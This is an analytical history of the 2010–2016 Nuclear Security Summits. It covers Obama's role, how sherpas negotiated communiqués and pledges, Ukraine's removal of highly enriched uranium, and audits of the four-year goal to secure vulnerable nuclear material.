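# Presidential leadership and sherpa diplomacy in the Nuclear Security Summits, 2010–2016

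## The four summits and how they were organised

The Nuclear Security Summits were four meetings at which the leaders of about fifty countries discussed how to keep the ingredients of nuclear weapons away from terrorists. US President Barack Obama announced the first in a speech in Prague in April 2009, where he also set a goal of securing all vulnerable nuclear material worldwide within four years. He hosted the first and last summits in Washington in 2010 and 2016. South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in 2012, and the Netherlands hosted the third in The Hague in 2014.

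### Nuclear security and the problem of theft

Nuclear security means preventing, detecting and responding to the theft, sabotage or illegal transfer of nuclear material, through measures such as posting guards at a reactor's gate. It is distinct from nuclear safety, which concerns accidents and includes measures such as backup cooling pumps.

The materials of most concern are highly enriched uranium (HEU) and separated plutonium, either of which can be used to make a nuclear bomb. HEU is at least 20 per cent uranium-235, an isotope that makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel and must be chemically separated from the spent fuel before it can be used in a weapon. Enriching uranium and separating plutonium both require large industrial plants that a terrorist group could not realistically build, so it would have to steal the material or buy it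 from a thief.

The remaining steps are easier. In *Descending From the Summit*, William Tobey (2016) cites a 1970s finding by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment that a small group with modest equipment and no classified knowledge could possibly design and build a crude device. The other conceivable route is to steal a finished weapon, which Laura Holgate, who led the American preparations for all four summits, considers extremely difficult in *The Nuclear Security Summits*. Governments can therefore best prevent a terrorist bomb by guarding the material or getting rid of it.

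Tobey puts world stocks at an estimated 1,366 tonnes of HEU and 507 tonnes of plutonium, about 83 per cent of it in military hands. The rest is in civilian stores, research reactors and plants that make medical isotopes. Anya Loukianova, in *Improving Nuclear Security*, reports that more than 50 states held over a kilogram of HEU or plutonium in the early 1990s, and that 25 still had stocks in 2015. Holgate's more recent figure is 22. Loukianova also cites 16 confirmed cases of illegal possession of such material between 1993 and 2013, from the database of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna-based body that issues nuclear security guidance.

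No terrorist has ever set off a nuclear device, and governments have long disagreed about how likely an attempt is. American intelligence analysts concluded in 1986 that a few groups might be able to do it but would probably hold back, because mass killing would alienate their sympathisers. Al-Qaeda's attacks of September 2001 cast serious doubt on that reasoning. Yet Tobey cites a survey by the Harvard scholars Matthew Bunn and Eben Harrell in which security officials in many countries still thought nuclear theft or sabotage implausible, a view that gives governments little reason to pay for better security.

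### What Obama inherited

American officials had been working to secure nuclear material abroad for nearly two decades when Obama took office. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush signed a law, written by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, that paid for securing and dismantling the former Soviet Union's weapons and material. Bill Clinton began all the major programmes that later administrations pursued, and George W. Bush doubled the budgets for nuclear security assistance after September 2001. In 2004 the US Department of Energy created the Global Threat Reduction Initiative, which removed HEU from research reactors abroad and helped convert the reactors to low-enriched uranium, which cannot be used to make a bomb. Bush and Russian President Vladimir Putin agreed at Bratislava in 2005 to speed up security work at Russian sites and finish it by 2008. By the end of 2008, according to Tobey,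 US programmes had converted 52 research reactors in 30 countries, moved nearly two tonnes of fissile material to secure storage, completed security upgrades at 148 Russian storage sites and given Russia radiation detectors for 160 border crossings. Russia had also diluted nearly 400 tonnes of HEU, which the United States bought as fuel for power stations.

Tobey, then a deputy administrator at the National Nuclear Security Administration, took these numbers from a leaflet the agency published in September 2008. The agency, part of the Energy Department, ran much of the work, so the leaflet is an account of its own record. But Loukianova's history is consistent with that account, as she calls the Global Threat Reduction Initiative the "muscle" behind Obama's four-year goal.

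Much of the legal groundwork existed too. In 2004 the UN Security Council had adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to secure its nuclear material. In 2005 governments had agreed an amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (the CPPNM Amendment), which extends the treaty's duty of protection from material in international transport to domestic facilities and material. By 2009 too few countries had ratified the amendment for it to take effect.

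Holgate says a summit was needed because experts already knew how to improve nuclear security, but leaders lacked the political will to make hard and often expensive decisions. She designed the summits, so she would be expected to hold this view. Still, it fits rather well with the fact that a treaty amendment was waiting for ratifications four years after its adoption.

### Who met, and when

| Date | City | Chair | Participants | Main additions |
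|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 April 2010 | Washington | Barack Obama | 47 countries, 3 organisations | A shared statement of the threat; the series' only work plan; the first national pledges |
| 26–27 March 2012 | Seoul | Lee Myung-bak | 53 countries, 4 organisations | Security of radioactive sources; the link between security and safety; the first joint pledges |
| 24–25 March 2014 | The Hague | Mark Rutte | 53 countries, 4 organisations | Voluntary ways to show other states that security is sound; closer work with industry; a crisis exercise for leaders |
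| 31 March–1 April 2016 | Washington | Barack Obama | 52 countries, 4 organisations | Action plans for five international bodies and initiatives; a contact group of officials |

The official Nuclear Security Summit site lists 47 countries for 2010, including the United States as host. Loukianova's figure of forty-six seems to leave out the United States. Azerbaijan, Denmark, Gabon, Hungary, Lithuania and Romania joined at Seoul, bringing the total to 53, and the Nuclear Security Summit's *2014* page lists the same 53 countries for The Hague. Russia stayed away in 2016, which explains why Reif and Horner (2016) report 52 in *Summit Looks Ahead Amid Concerns*. The three organisations at the first summit were the United Nations, the IAEA and the European Union, and Interpol joined them from 2012.

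Holgate and a small group of colleagues drew up the original guest list. They looked for countries on every continent with different experiences of nuclear weapons and nuclear energy, and their final selection held more than 98 per cent of the world's weapons-usable material. Obama wanted a group small enough to have a real discussion, which ruled out the existing multilateral bodies and let the White House choose the participants. India, Israel and Pakistan attended, although all three have nuclear arsenals and none belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to NTI, the Obama administration left out Iran, North Korea and Syria because it considered that they were not complying with their international obligations.

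The agenda was narrow. In 2010 it covered nuclear explosives but not the "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive packed with radioactive material that would spread contamination and panic without a nuclear blast. Only one sentence of the final text dealt with military stocks. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance*, the focus throughout the summits stayed on civilian material, which Tobey estimates is about a sixth of the total.

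### Sherpas, communiqués and gifts

Much of the work took place before the leaders arrived. A sherpa is the senior official who prepares a summit for a leader and can speak on the leader's behalf. Diplomats had long used the word at Group of Seven meetings, borrowing it from the guides who take climbers up Himalayan peaks. The sherpa's deputy, the sous-sherpa, negotiates the substance and the text. Holgate was the sous-sherpa for the United States. Some lower-ranking officials were called "yaks".

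For each summit, these officials negotiated a communiqué line by line. All participants had to adopt this non-binding statement by consensus, so its wording is cautious. In the White House's *Communiqué of the Washington Nuclear Security Summit* (2010), for instance, the leaders encourage converting reactors from HEU to low-enriched fuel, but only "where technically and economically feasible". When reporters asked about such phrases at the time, Gary Samore, the White House official who managed the summits in Obama's first term, replied that nuclear security is fundamentally a sovereign responsibility. He added that governments would not agree to give the IAEA the authority over security that it has over safeguards, the checks that a country is not diverting civilian material to weapons (Charnysh and Horner, *World Leaders Vow to Boost Nuclear Security*).

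The more concrete results came from pledges that did not need everyone's consent. A house gift is a voluntary pledge that one country brings to a summit. The best-known house gift of 2010 came from Ukraine, which promised to give up its stockpile of about 90 kilograms of HEU by 2012, with American money and technical help, and had done so by the Seoul summit. A gift basket is a joint pledge by a group of willing countries, outside the consensus communiqué. In one of the first, Belgium, France, South Korea and the United States announced a joint project on denser low-enriched fuel, so that more research reactors could stop using HEU. Countries offered 13 gift baskets in 2012, 14 in 2014 and 21 in 2016. At later summits, governments also reported on what they had done to meet earlier pledges.

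Counts of the summit pledges differ. For 2010 alone, the official site lists over 70 from 32 countries, and the Arms Control Association lists 67 from 30. The White House (2016) claimed over 260 for the first three summits and said that countries had carried out more than three-quarters of them. Tobey counts nearly 300 national commitments for the whole series. Holgate's much larger figure, 935, also includes institutional achievements. Tobey notes the difficulty of telling a new commitment from work already in progress. For example, Charnysh and Horner list Chile's surrender of 18 kilograms of HEU among the steps surrounding the first summit, but the material had left the country by ship on 4 March, more than five weeks before the leaders met. The totals are therefore poor evidence of what the summits caused, and individual cases such as Ukraine's are better evidence.

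### Voluntary, and outside the UN

All of these outputs were voluntary. The White House's *Work Plan of the Washington Nuclear Security Summit*, the detailed companion to the 2010 communiqué, describes itself as a "political commitment" that states carry out "on a voluntary basis". The leaders in Seoul renewed those political commitments, and the White House's *Nuclear Security Summit 2016 Communiqué* (2016) states that the last summit's action plans are also voluntary. Leaders could urge each other to ratify the CPPNM Amendment, which is legally binding, but the summits themselves created no legal duties.

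Tobey makes a good case that this could work anyway. A country that guards its plutonium better is somewhat safer even if its neighbours do nothing, and the cost is small beside that of most nuclear operations. Governments therefore do not need a treaty to protect them from cheats, as they might when disarming or cutting emissions, where a country that acts alone may end up weaker or poorer than its rivals.

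However, the argument holds only for governments that feel threatened. Holgate observes that some non-aligned states, broadly the developing countries outside the old Cold War blocs, regard nuclear security as a favour to the West. Thieves can be expected to target the least secure stores of nuclear material. Under a voluntary scheme, the governments that most need to act will tend to do the least, unless someone gives them another reason to act.

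The summits were also held outside the UN and the IAEA, although the heads of both took part. Holgate wanted to avoid the negotiating pitfalls of UN procedure, while many diplomats feared that the summits would compete with the institutions already doing this work. American officials answered that they meant to strengthen those institutions and did not intend the series to be permanent. The arrangement was quick to set up, but it meant that no standing body had a duty to call the next meeting. Obama asked South Korean President Lee Myung-bak to host the second summit, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Loukianova writes that officials were preparing the third summit assuming it would be the last, until Obama announced in Berlin in June 2013 that he would host a fourth.

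The president called the meetings, officials negotiated most of the outcomes, and the Korean and Dutch hosts each had an agenda to shape. Who did what is partly on record, but it is harder to establish what would have happened without the president, because so much was already under way in 2009. Some reactor conversions and uranium shipments would surely have gone ahead. Ukraine is a less certain case. Obama said that the United States had been pressing it about its HEU for some ten years, and that it agreed "in part because of this conference". How much of the series' results can be credited to him depends on how large a part the summits played in such decisions, in Ukraine and elsewhere.

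## How Obama brought other leaders to the table

### From Purdue to Prague

The proposal for a summit dates from Obama's first presidential campaign. On 16 July 2008 he spoke at Purdue University in Indiana about nuclear, biological and cyber threats. In *Remarks in West Lafayette, Indiana* (2008), Obama called nuclear terrorism the gravest danger facing the country and promised to secure all loose nuclear material around the world during his first term, but he did not mention a summit. A fact sheet released the same day, the Obama Campaign's *Obama's New Plan to Confront 21st Century Threats* (2008), committed him to hold a summit in 2009, "and regularly thereafter", for the leaders of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) "and other key countries". Tobey noticed that press reports of the day mentioned a summit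 although the speech did not. The fact sheet explains this more simply than Tobey's supposition that the idea came up in questions or in a background briefing.

Some experts saw the plan as campaign positioning. Arthur Keller, who had worked on weapons proliferation at the CIA until 2006, told the Los Angeles Times (2008) that it seemed meant to "shore up his national security credentials" and would require serious money and a major diplomatic effort. But Obama had already worked with Richard Lugar in the Senate on a law to speed up the pursuit of loose nuclear material.

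Accounts differ on whose idea the summit was. *The 2010 Nuclear Security Summit at Washington* (Gill, 2020) credits Obama himself, though Gill, an Indian diplomat who took part in the process, saw it from outside the White House. Holgate was one of about 200 people who advised the campaign on non-proliferation. She told Suzuki in a 2018 interview that she had later found a memo among her notes from that group (*Nuclear Security Policy of the Obama Administration*). The memo urged the candidate to give a speech on nuclear security and mentioned a summit. The first draft proposed a meeting of only the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. A later draft added "other interested countries", but Holgate does not know who made the change.

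That wording is close to the fact sheet's, so the pledge probably grew out of the memo. Both accounts can be true if advisers drafted the idea and the candidate adopted it. The adoption matters more here, because no adviser could commit the United States to hosting a summit. The added words also mattered, because a meeting of the five would have left out Ukraine, Chile, Mexico and all the other countries that later gave up their HEU.

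Obama made the pledge official on 5 April 2009. *Remarks in Prague, Czech Republic* (Obama, 2009) gives the summit one sentence, after calls for a new arms reduction treaty with Russia, a ban on nuclear tests and a stronger Non-Proliferation Treaty. He now said the United States would host it "within the next year", but he no longer said who would come or promised that the meetings would recur. PolitiFact, a fact-checking site that tracked his campaign promises, at first rated this one a compromise because the summit would be a year late. *Two summits on preventing nuclear terrorism held, one scheduled for 2014* (Jacobson, 2012) reports that the site changed the rating after leaders had met in both 2010 and 2012.

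Obama publicly committed himself to the first Nuclear Security Summit before his staff had worked out what it would do. On 8 July 2009, during a Group of Eight summit in Italy, the White House set the meeting for March 2010 and said it expected 25 to 30 countries. Mark Lippert, chief of staff of the National Security Council, told reporters he hoped it would end with "some sort of communiqué", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit Planned for March*. Holgate joined the council's staff that summer to design the meeting; she gave the month as July when she spoke to Suzuki and as August in a later article. She received a slim folder with a couple of sheets of paper and had little other guidance besides the Prague speech.

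### Why leaders and not ministers

Nuclear security is not an obvious subject for presidents, because it is technical and officials far below the head of government make most of the decisions. Tobey gives further reasons for caution about involving leaders. Diplomats normally bring them in to conclude a finished deal, or to break a deadlock when everything else has failed, because a failure at the top can close off other routes to an agreement. Leaders may also know too little to be useful. At the Yalta conference in 1945, the British official Alexander Cadogan complained in private that the "Great Men" did not know what they were talking about and had to be educated.

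Holgate saw educating the leaders as part of the purpose. She told Suzuki that the hard decisions remaining in 2009 do not percolate up from the bottom of a government. Giving up HEU may involve a research institute that wants to keep it, a finance ministry that has to pay for new fuel and a foreign ministry that wants something in return. Only the head of government can overrule all of them. The briefings also informed the officials who passed them up to the leader. Tobey cites Anne Harrington, a deputy administrator of the National Nuclear Security Administration, who observed that if the leader had to know about the subject, the minister did too, and so on down the bureaucracy.

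A senior US official who attended all four summits gave Tobey several more reasons. A summit could bring improvements within months, whereas a treaty or a revised international standard takes years. It could also overcome bureaucratic delays, since many removals, reactor conversions and security upgrades were already planned and lacked only final approval. And the heads of bodies such as the IAEA and Interpol would gain standing by appearing beside presidents. The unnamed official described this last aim in almost the same four verbs that Holgate uses (empower, elevate, energize, enhance), so the list is better read as the administration's shared case than as independent support for hers.

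American officials also wanted to establish the principle that heads of government cannot delegate their responsibility for the security of fissile material. They borrowed the idea from industry, where the chief executives of companies that hold such material accept a similar responsibility. Sherpas and academics discussed it at several meetings hosted by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-governmental organisation in Washington. US negotiators then tried to write the principle into the 2016 communiqué, but secured only the sentence "We, as leaders, are conscious of our responsibility." Tobey takes the weak wording as a clear sign that some leaders were still reluctant to accept the responsibility.

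### Who came, and why

The guest list grew from between 25 and 30 countries in July 2009 to 43 by the start of 2010 and 45 by late March, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Summit Set to Host World Leaders*. Diehl and Humphrey's *The April 2010 Nuclear Security Summit* reports that the White House ultimately invited 46. An American official said in March that he expected countries to send their top people because the invitation came from Obama, and he was mostly right. Tobey counts 38 of the 47 delegations with a head of state or government. Gordon Brown stayed in Britain, citing the coming election. The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, cancelled abruptly, allegedly to avoid questions about his country's nuclear weapons.

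With forty-seven countries, the first summit was larger than the small group Obama had in mind. Tobey points out that giving each head of delegation ten minutes to speak would have taken more than eight hours. But the summit reached governments that earlier efforts had not. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Ben Rhodes, Deputy National Security Advisor for Strategic Communications*, held as the summit closed, Samore credited the Bush administration with building most of the legal and financial instruments the summit relied on. But he thought that regions such as Asia, Latin America, Africa and the Middle East had not been much concerned with the threat until leaders from all of them met in Washington. Inviting so many countries probably also made it more awkward for any one leader to decline.

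Much of the summits' attraction was Obama himself. Tobey cites Pew Research Center surveys that asked people whether they trusted the US president to "do the right thing in world affairs". Across 24 countries, this confidence rose by an average of more than 38 points between 2008 and 2009, when Obama replaced Bush. In half of those countries, more than 70 per cent of respondents had confidence in him. Tobey concludes that foreign leaders wanted to be seen with Obama and willingly accepted discussing nuclear security as "the cover charge". Holgate likewise writes that his "star power" would draw in even leaders who were preoccupied with other matters.

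These figures measure public opinion of Obama, so leaders' reasons for travelling have to be inferred. Part of the jump reflects low public confidence in Bush. Still, an elected leader has an obvious reason to be photographed with someone most voters at home trust. Tobey had served in the Bush administration and had no evident motive to flatter its successor, so his agreement makes Holgate's view somewhat more credible. However, he thinks the process later suffered from its close association with Obama.

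### From invitation to pledge

In Holgate's account, attracting leaders to Washington helped secure uranium because they did not want to turn up "either ignorant or empty-handed". Once a president had accepted, officials at home had to explain to him how well the country guarded its nuclear material and find something for him to announce.

The Americans had worked out what they most wanted from each country, and US embassies then asked for it in demarches, which are formal requests from one government to another. Senior officials in Washington also approached their counterparts directly, offering technical help or encouragement. Holgate and her colleagues explained their work to foreign embassies in Washington and at meetings of the IAEA and the Global Partnership, the Group of Eight's programme against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. They had to persuade many participants who,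 Gill recalls, were at first sceptical or even suspicious of American intentions.

At the closing briefing, Samore said the administration had used the summit "shamelessly as a forcing event" to ask countries for house gifts. Tobey imagines a leader telling a subordinate that he is about to meet Obama and wants no embarrassing incidents. No such conversation is on record, but some plausibly took place.

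Leaders also valued private meetings with Obama, and he could choose whom to meet. Malaysia had been an important hub for the smuggling network of the Pakistani nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan. Days before the summit, it approved a law to curb exports of weapons-related goods, and Obama then held a separate meeting with its prime minister, Najib Razak. Diehl and Humphrey think the meeting may have been meant to recognize the new law. They mention Washington's search for support from non-aligned countries for sanctions on Iran as another possible motive.

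The United States brought gifts of its own. For the first time, it invited the IAEA to review security at a government research reactor that runs on HEU. Countries had tended to see these reviews as a form of assistance, and Holgate wanted to show that rich countries with mature nuclear programmes could also learn from them. Britain and France agreed to host reviews too. The United States set a weaker example on treaties. When Holgate reached the White House, she was shocked to discover that the country had not ratified the CPPNM Amendment. Congress had to pass legislation first, and ratification took until 2015, so for most of the summit period American officials were urging other governments to ratify an amendment that the United States had not yet ratified.

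The response in 2010 was good. Holgate counted about 30 countries, out of 50 participants, that had come with something new to offer, fewer than Samore had suggested when he told reporters a few minutes earlier that almost every country had done so. Some offers came very late. Argentina signed an agreement with the United States on radiation detectors for ports that same afternoon, after Holgate had finished her slide.

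### Ukraine's uranium

Ukraine is the best test of what the presidential approach added. It had HEU at research reactors left over from the Soviet Union, and American officials had been trying to remove it since the Soviet collapse. Pomper (2016) writes in *Nuclear Materials* that political obstacles in Kyiv had blocked these efforts for nearly two decades.

Ukraine still had to decide to let the material go, but the United States and Russia already had the technical knowledge to move such fuel. In 2002, for instance, they had worked with Serbia, the IAEA and NTI to ship more than 45 kilograms of weapons-usable material to Russia from a poorly protected research reactor at Vinca.

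That decision came with the first summit in April 2010, and the last of the HEU had left for Russia by March 2012, some nine months ahead of the deadline. Holgate describes the removal as something that "we asked the president of Ukraine to do". Pomper goes further and says that Washington made Ukraine's participation in the summits conditional on action, at which point "the final hurdles came down". If he is right, Washington used the invitation as leverage, which worked only because Ukraine's leader wanted to attend. Pomper gives no source for the condition, but it fits Obama's remark that Ukraine had agreed partly because of the conference.

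Viktor Yanukovych had become Ukraine's president only in February 2010, and a new leader who wanted good relations with Washington might have agreed without a summit. American money and technical help may also have influenced him. The record does not show how much each of these causes mattered. But the routine technical programme had been available for years without result, so it is unlikely to have produced a Ukrainian decision in that particular month. Obama's request, and the chance to announce the result beside him, probably gave Yanukovych a reason to settle a question that his predecessors had left alone.

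The amount of material is less certain than the outcome. The figure usually given for the 2010 pledge is 90 kilograms, but Diehl and Humphrey report about 107 kilograms of HEU and 56 kilograms of spent fuel, and Pomper gives a total of 234 kilograms of HEU. They are probably counting different batches. In its fact sheet for the 2016 summit, the White House described the material as enough for four bombs and said that none remained.

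The removal seemed more important after 2014, when Russian troops moved into Crimea and fighting broke out in eastern Ukraine. Some of the HEU had been in Kharkiv, a city that Holgate describes as caught up in the instability. She points out that Kharkiv was calm when the Americans made their request in 2010 and when they finished in 2012. She concludes that governments should remove material whenever they can, because they cannot tell which places will become dangerous.

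A second agreement at the 2010 summit shows that a leader's signature can mean much less when no material moves. In 2000 the United States and Russia had each agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium, but for ten years they could not agree on how to implement the deal. They signed a protocol on those details at the summit, and Samore credited Obama's "commitment and passion on this issue". Gill lists the agreement among projects that the summit "quickly completed", but the two governments had completed only the paperwork and did not expect to start disposing of the plutonium until 2018.

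### A threat that many guests did not believe in

Holgate herself makes the most damaging criticism of the summits. When Suzuki asked what they had left unfinished, she said that "we really papered over the lack of a common threat perception". In her view, most countries do not believe that nuclear terrorism is a real threat, and they went along with the Americans because they got to meet Obama and did not want to be left out of the conversation. Their leaders approved communiqués that ranked nuclear terrorism among the greatest threats to security, but she said this was "not really true for most of the countries in the room".

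Samore had said the opposite in 2010. He acknowledged that he and Holgate had met with scepticism when they began their preparations, but told reporters that the summit had "really removed that doubt". Holgate's account is more credible. Samore was speaking for the White House within hours of the closing session, before anyone could know how governments would behave. Holgate spoke eight years later and was criticising her own work. By then she had also served as US ambassador to the IAEA in Vienna, where she saw opinion on the threat divide between richer northern countries and the developing south.

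The disagreement became public in 2014, when a group of countries that favoured disarmament used a gift basket to declare that the largest nuclear danger was the weapons that nuclear-armed states already had, and that disarmament would eliminate the risk of nuclear terrorism. They repeated the statement in 2016. Holgate calls it a *cri de coeur* and rejects both claims. The countries were frustrated because Obama had promised progress on both disarmament and nuclear security in his Prague speech, and they were still working on nuclear security, his priority, after disarmament had stalled. The United States and Russia had signed the New START arms reduction treaty just before the first summit, but by 2014 it was becoming clear that no further round of cuts would follow soon.

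Defenders of the summits can argue that leaders' reasons for coming don't matter if they gave up the material anyway. Once HEU has left a country, it can't be stolen there, whether the government gave it up out of fear of terrorism or for a photo opportunity. By Tobey's count, 13 countries and Taiwan got rid of all their HEU during the summit years, and more than three tonnes of fissile material went to secure storage in the United States or Russia. The White House counted 14 countries and Taiwan, and Holgate has said 17. In its 2016 fact sheet, the White House wrote that crediting the pledges exclusively to the summits would be an overstatement, but that they would "almost certainly not all" have happened without that kind of pressure from the top. Ukraine's case supports this limited claim.

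The defence works well for removals, because a leader has to agree to them only once, but less well for material that stays where it is. Someone has to guard that material, train the guards and pay for both every year, and a sceptical government may lose interest once its leader has met Obama.

Some leaders accepted the invitation but did not change their position. South Africa holds hundreds of kilograms of HEU from its abandoned weapons programme at Pelindaba, which armed intruders attacked in 2007. American officials worked hard to get the HEU removed, and tried presenting the removal as a commercial deal when the South Africans objected to the security argument. South Africa replied that the material was under IAEA safeguards and asked why anyone was worried, but safeguards do not prevent theft. Relations between the two governments were poor under President Jacob Zuma, and Holgate recalls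 him saying at one of the summits, more or less, that South Africa would keep its HEU until all the HEU in the world was under safeguards. When she spoke to Suzuki in 2018, South Africa was the only African country that still had any.

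## How the four-year goal and the summit dates set the pace

In the Prague speech where he promised the first summit, Obama also announced an international effort to "secure all vulnerable nuclear material around the world within four years".

### Where the four years came from

Tobey credits two Harvard researchers, Bunn and Wier (2006), with first proposing a four-year effort in *Securing the Bomb 2006*. The report, commissioned by NTI, urged world leaders to form a fast-moving coalition and lock down all nuclear weapons and weapons-usable material "as rapidly as possible". Four years is also the length of an American presidential term, and Obama had promised at Purdue in 2008 to finish this work in his first term.

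Anticipating the four-year goal, officials at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began writing a plan in 2008, based on what the presidential candidates were saying. By 2010, the NNSA was the only agency with a detailed written plan that named specific sites. Both findings come from *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2010), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for the US Congress.

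At the first summit, the leaders of 47 countries endorsed the goal in their communiqué. This turned an American promise into a shared one, but the endorsement was not binding and gave no country a specific share of the work.

Officials also gave different dates for the end of the four years. The period ended in April 2013 if counted from Prague. GAO's audit *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2015) reports that the National Security Council (NSC) told US agencies in 2011 that the initiative would close at the end of 2013, although the work would continue as long as vulnerable material existed. In October 2011 Samore expected the period to end in 2014, according to Arms Control Today's *End of Nuclear Security Summits Mulled* (2011). He was apparently counting from the first summit.

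### What "vulnerable" and "secure" meant

The larger difficulty was that nobody outside the government could tell what would count as success. Just before the 2014 summit, Duyeon Kim of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation complained in the Arms Control Association's *How to Sustain Nuclear Security* that the White House had still not publicly defined "vulnerable nuclear material" or explained how it would measure progress.

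The NSC's seven-page strategy document defined HEU, plutonium and uranium-233 (another isotope that can fuel a bomb) as vulnerable if their holders did not secure them in line with IAEA guidelines. That definition would have made a usable test, but NSC officials told GAO in 2010 that they took a broader view, in which any material that could go into a bomb is inherently dangerous and even some stocks in rich countries might count as vulnerable. In a 2010 report for Harvard's Project on Managing the Atom, Bunn read the goal more broadly still, as covering all nuclear weapons and all weapons-usable material.

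A country can solve the problem with better locks and guards if material is vulnerable only when its protection falls short of the guidelines. But if all such material is dangerous wherever it is kept, the only solution is to get rid of it, and most of it belongs to armed forces that have no intention of giving it up.

Governments could also endorse the goal but decide that it did not apply to them. Russia, which had the largest stocks of nuclear material, endorsed it in April 2010 and, on the last day of the summit, published a memorandum stating that it had no vulnerable nuclear material or facilities, as Charnysh and Horner reported. Yet American and Russian programmes had upgraded only 195 of the 214 Russian buildings on their list that held nuclear material and were still working through the rest. Russia also kept the Americans out of three large weapons plants.

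The meaning of "secure" was also unclear. The strategy document set the IAEA guidelines as the minimum, but NSC and NNSA officials told the auditors that nuclear security is a long-term effort with no natural end. Equipment wears out, and a country has to keep paying for guards after American assistance stops.

The United States had difficulty checking whether countries met even the minimum standard. The guidelines are advisory, and American inspectors can visit foreign sites only when the host agrees. GAO found that host countries met the guidelines on only about half of the US visits between 1994 and 2010 to sites holding US-supplied material. In 2015 it identified 11 sites, holding more than 3,500 kilograms of US-supplied HEU in total, that no US team had visited for over 20 years. The administration could not have certified that all vulnerable material was secure, because it did not know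 the condition of some of the material the United States had exported.

When GAO raised these problems in 2010, NSC officials replied that they did not regard four years as a hard deadline and that Obama had never said the work would or should be complete by then. They described the goal as a "forcing function" that would speed up American programmes, make agencies work together and get other countries to take more responsibility. This reply is hard to reconcile with the plain words of the Prague speech. But it is a believable account of how the administration used the goal, and it matches what Samore was telling reporters about the summits.

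Some vagueness was sensible, because a public list of the worst-guarded sites would have helped thieves and embarrassed governments whose consent the Americans needed. But secrecy does not explain every gap, since GAO had access to classified documents and still found no overall cost estimate, no timetable and no plan that matched agencies to sites. The NNSA thought it would have to bring forward about $700 million from later budgets, but the NSC rejected the figure because it included work outside the initiative. NSC officials said that writing one integrated plan could take years, although the whole programme was meant to take four.

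### The results at the end of 2013

By February 2011, two years after Obama took office, American officials were already admitting that the work would take more than four years. Kim also noticed that the White House had begun to call the plan a four-year "effort" instead of a "goal", and she took this as a quiet acknowledgement of delay. The officials' admission is much stronger evidence than the change of wording, which is weak because Obama had already called the plan an "effort" in Prague.

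GAO made the most careful assessment in 2015. Because the goal had no public measure, the auditors compared the Energy Department's results with the targets in its May 2009 budget request. Their assessment covered April 2009 to December 2013, nine months longer than the four years Obama had named.

| Activity | Target | Result | Amount spent (2014 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing or disposing of HEU and plutonium | 1,201 kg | 1,616 kg | $531 million |
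| Diluting Russian HEU to low-enriched uranium | 2,700 kg | 4,900 kg | $70 million |
| Improving physical protection | 43 buildings | 32 buildings | $49 million |
| Converting foreign reactors from HEU | 34 reactors | 23 reactors | $5 million |

The department beat its two targets for material but missed the two for buildings and reactors. Its officials blamed political obstacles, including access to key sites, and technical ones, such as delays in developing new fuel for high-performance reactors. All 32 buildings were at three sites in Russia, so the result depended heavily on one government's cooperation. Meeting all four targets would still not have achieved the goal announced in Prague, because the department set them for its own programmes and did not try to count all the world's vulnerable material.

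GAO also did not accept some of the department's claims. In 2013 officials had reported disposing of a further 1,240 kilograms of HEU in Britain and 112 kilograms in Japan. The auditors learned that the British had diluted nearly all of their material in the 1980s and 1990s, and that nobody could show whether the Japanese material was diluted before or after the Prague speech. These two batches may partly explain why later totals are so much higher. The London think tank BASIC (2016) reports that over 3.2 tonnes had been removed or disposed of by the last summit, twice GAO's figure for the end of 2013. Shipments after 2013 may not account for the whole difference.

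Whichever total is right, it is tiny compared with the roughly 780 tonnes of HEU and 226 tonnes of separated plutonium that GAO reports outside the United States. But most of that material is in Russia, and GAO says a weapon could require as little as 25 kilograms of weapons-grade HEU or 8 kilograms of plutonium. A small stock at a poorly guarded research reactor can matter more than tonnes inside a military complex, so weight alone is a poor measure of what the programme achieved.

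Outside analysts mostly praised the progress but agreed that the job was unfinished. Choubey's *From Sprint to Marathon*, written after the 2014 summit, described the summits as a sprint within a marathon, in which countries had raced to remove material but still had to build lasting security. BASIC applauded the removals but added that the risk of nuclear terrorism was by no means gone. A decade after the four-year deadline, GAO's *Overseas Nuclear Material Security* (2023) still found inadequate security at nuclear facilities in some countries.

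### A deadline every two years

The four-year goal was so vague that it was hard to tell whether it had been missed, and no government was answerable if it was. But the summits had fixed dates, and leaders who accepted the invitation were expected to bring something. Samore told Tobey in 2016 that the main value of the meetings had been "to create an action forcing event", since leaders wanted achievements to show.

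A single summit could have done that once, but the series repeated it because each meeting set up the next. In April 2010 the leaders already knew they would meet again in Seoul in 2012, where others would ask what had become of their pledges. Samore predicted at the time that countries would arrive with "even bigger and better house gifts". Officials with a stalled project now had a deadline they could use to press a reluctant ministry, and if they missed it, they knew another would follow two years later.

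Ukraine, for example, finished removing its HEU in March 2012, the month of the Seoul summit. BASIC reports that countries had met over 90 per cent of their 2010 commitments within two years. Holgate told Suzuki that, just before the fourth summit, countries had met about 80 per cent of their commitments from the first three. Governments had had at least two years to carry out each pledge, so the lower figure may mean that the later pledges were harder or that enthusiasm had dropped. But the two counts come from different people, and governments themselves reported much of what they had done.

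Tobey also sees a weakness in the timetable. The summits were regular but finite, a combination he calls unusual. An open-ended series such as the Group of Seven can build commitment to a lasting process, and a one-off conference can create urgency because there is no second chance. The Nuclear Security Summits risked doing neither. But Tobey also writes that the repeated deadlines "necessarily focused energy" on finishing projects, and the results of the first two years support this point more than his criticism.

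In the Seoul communiqué, the leaders added two target dates that fitted the four-year goal and the next summit. They encouraged states to announce, by the end of 2013, specific voluntary steps to minimise civilian use of HEU, and urged them to bring the CPPNM Amendment into force by 2014. A government could meet the HEU target without moving any uranium, but bringing the amendment into force required dozens of national parliaments to act, which a president who wanted to please Obama could not always deliver.

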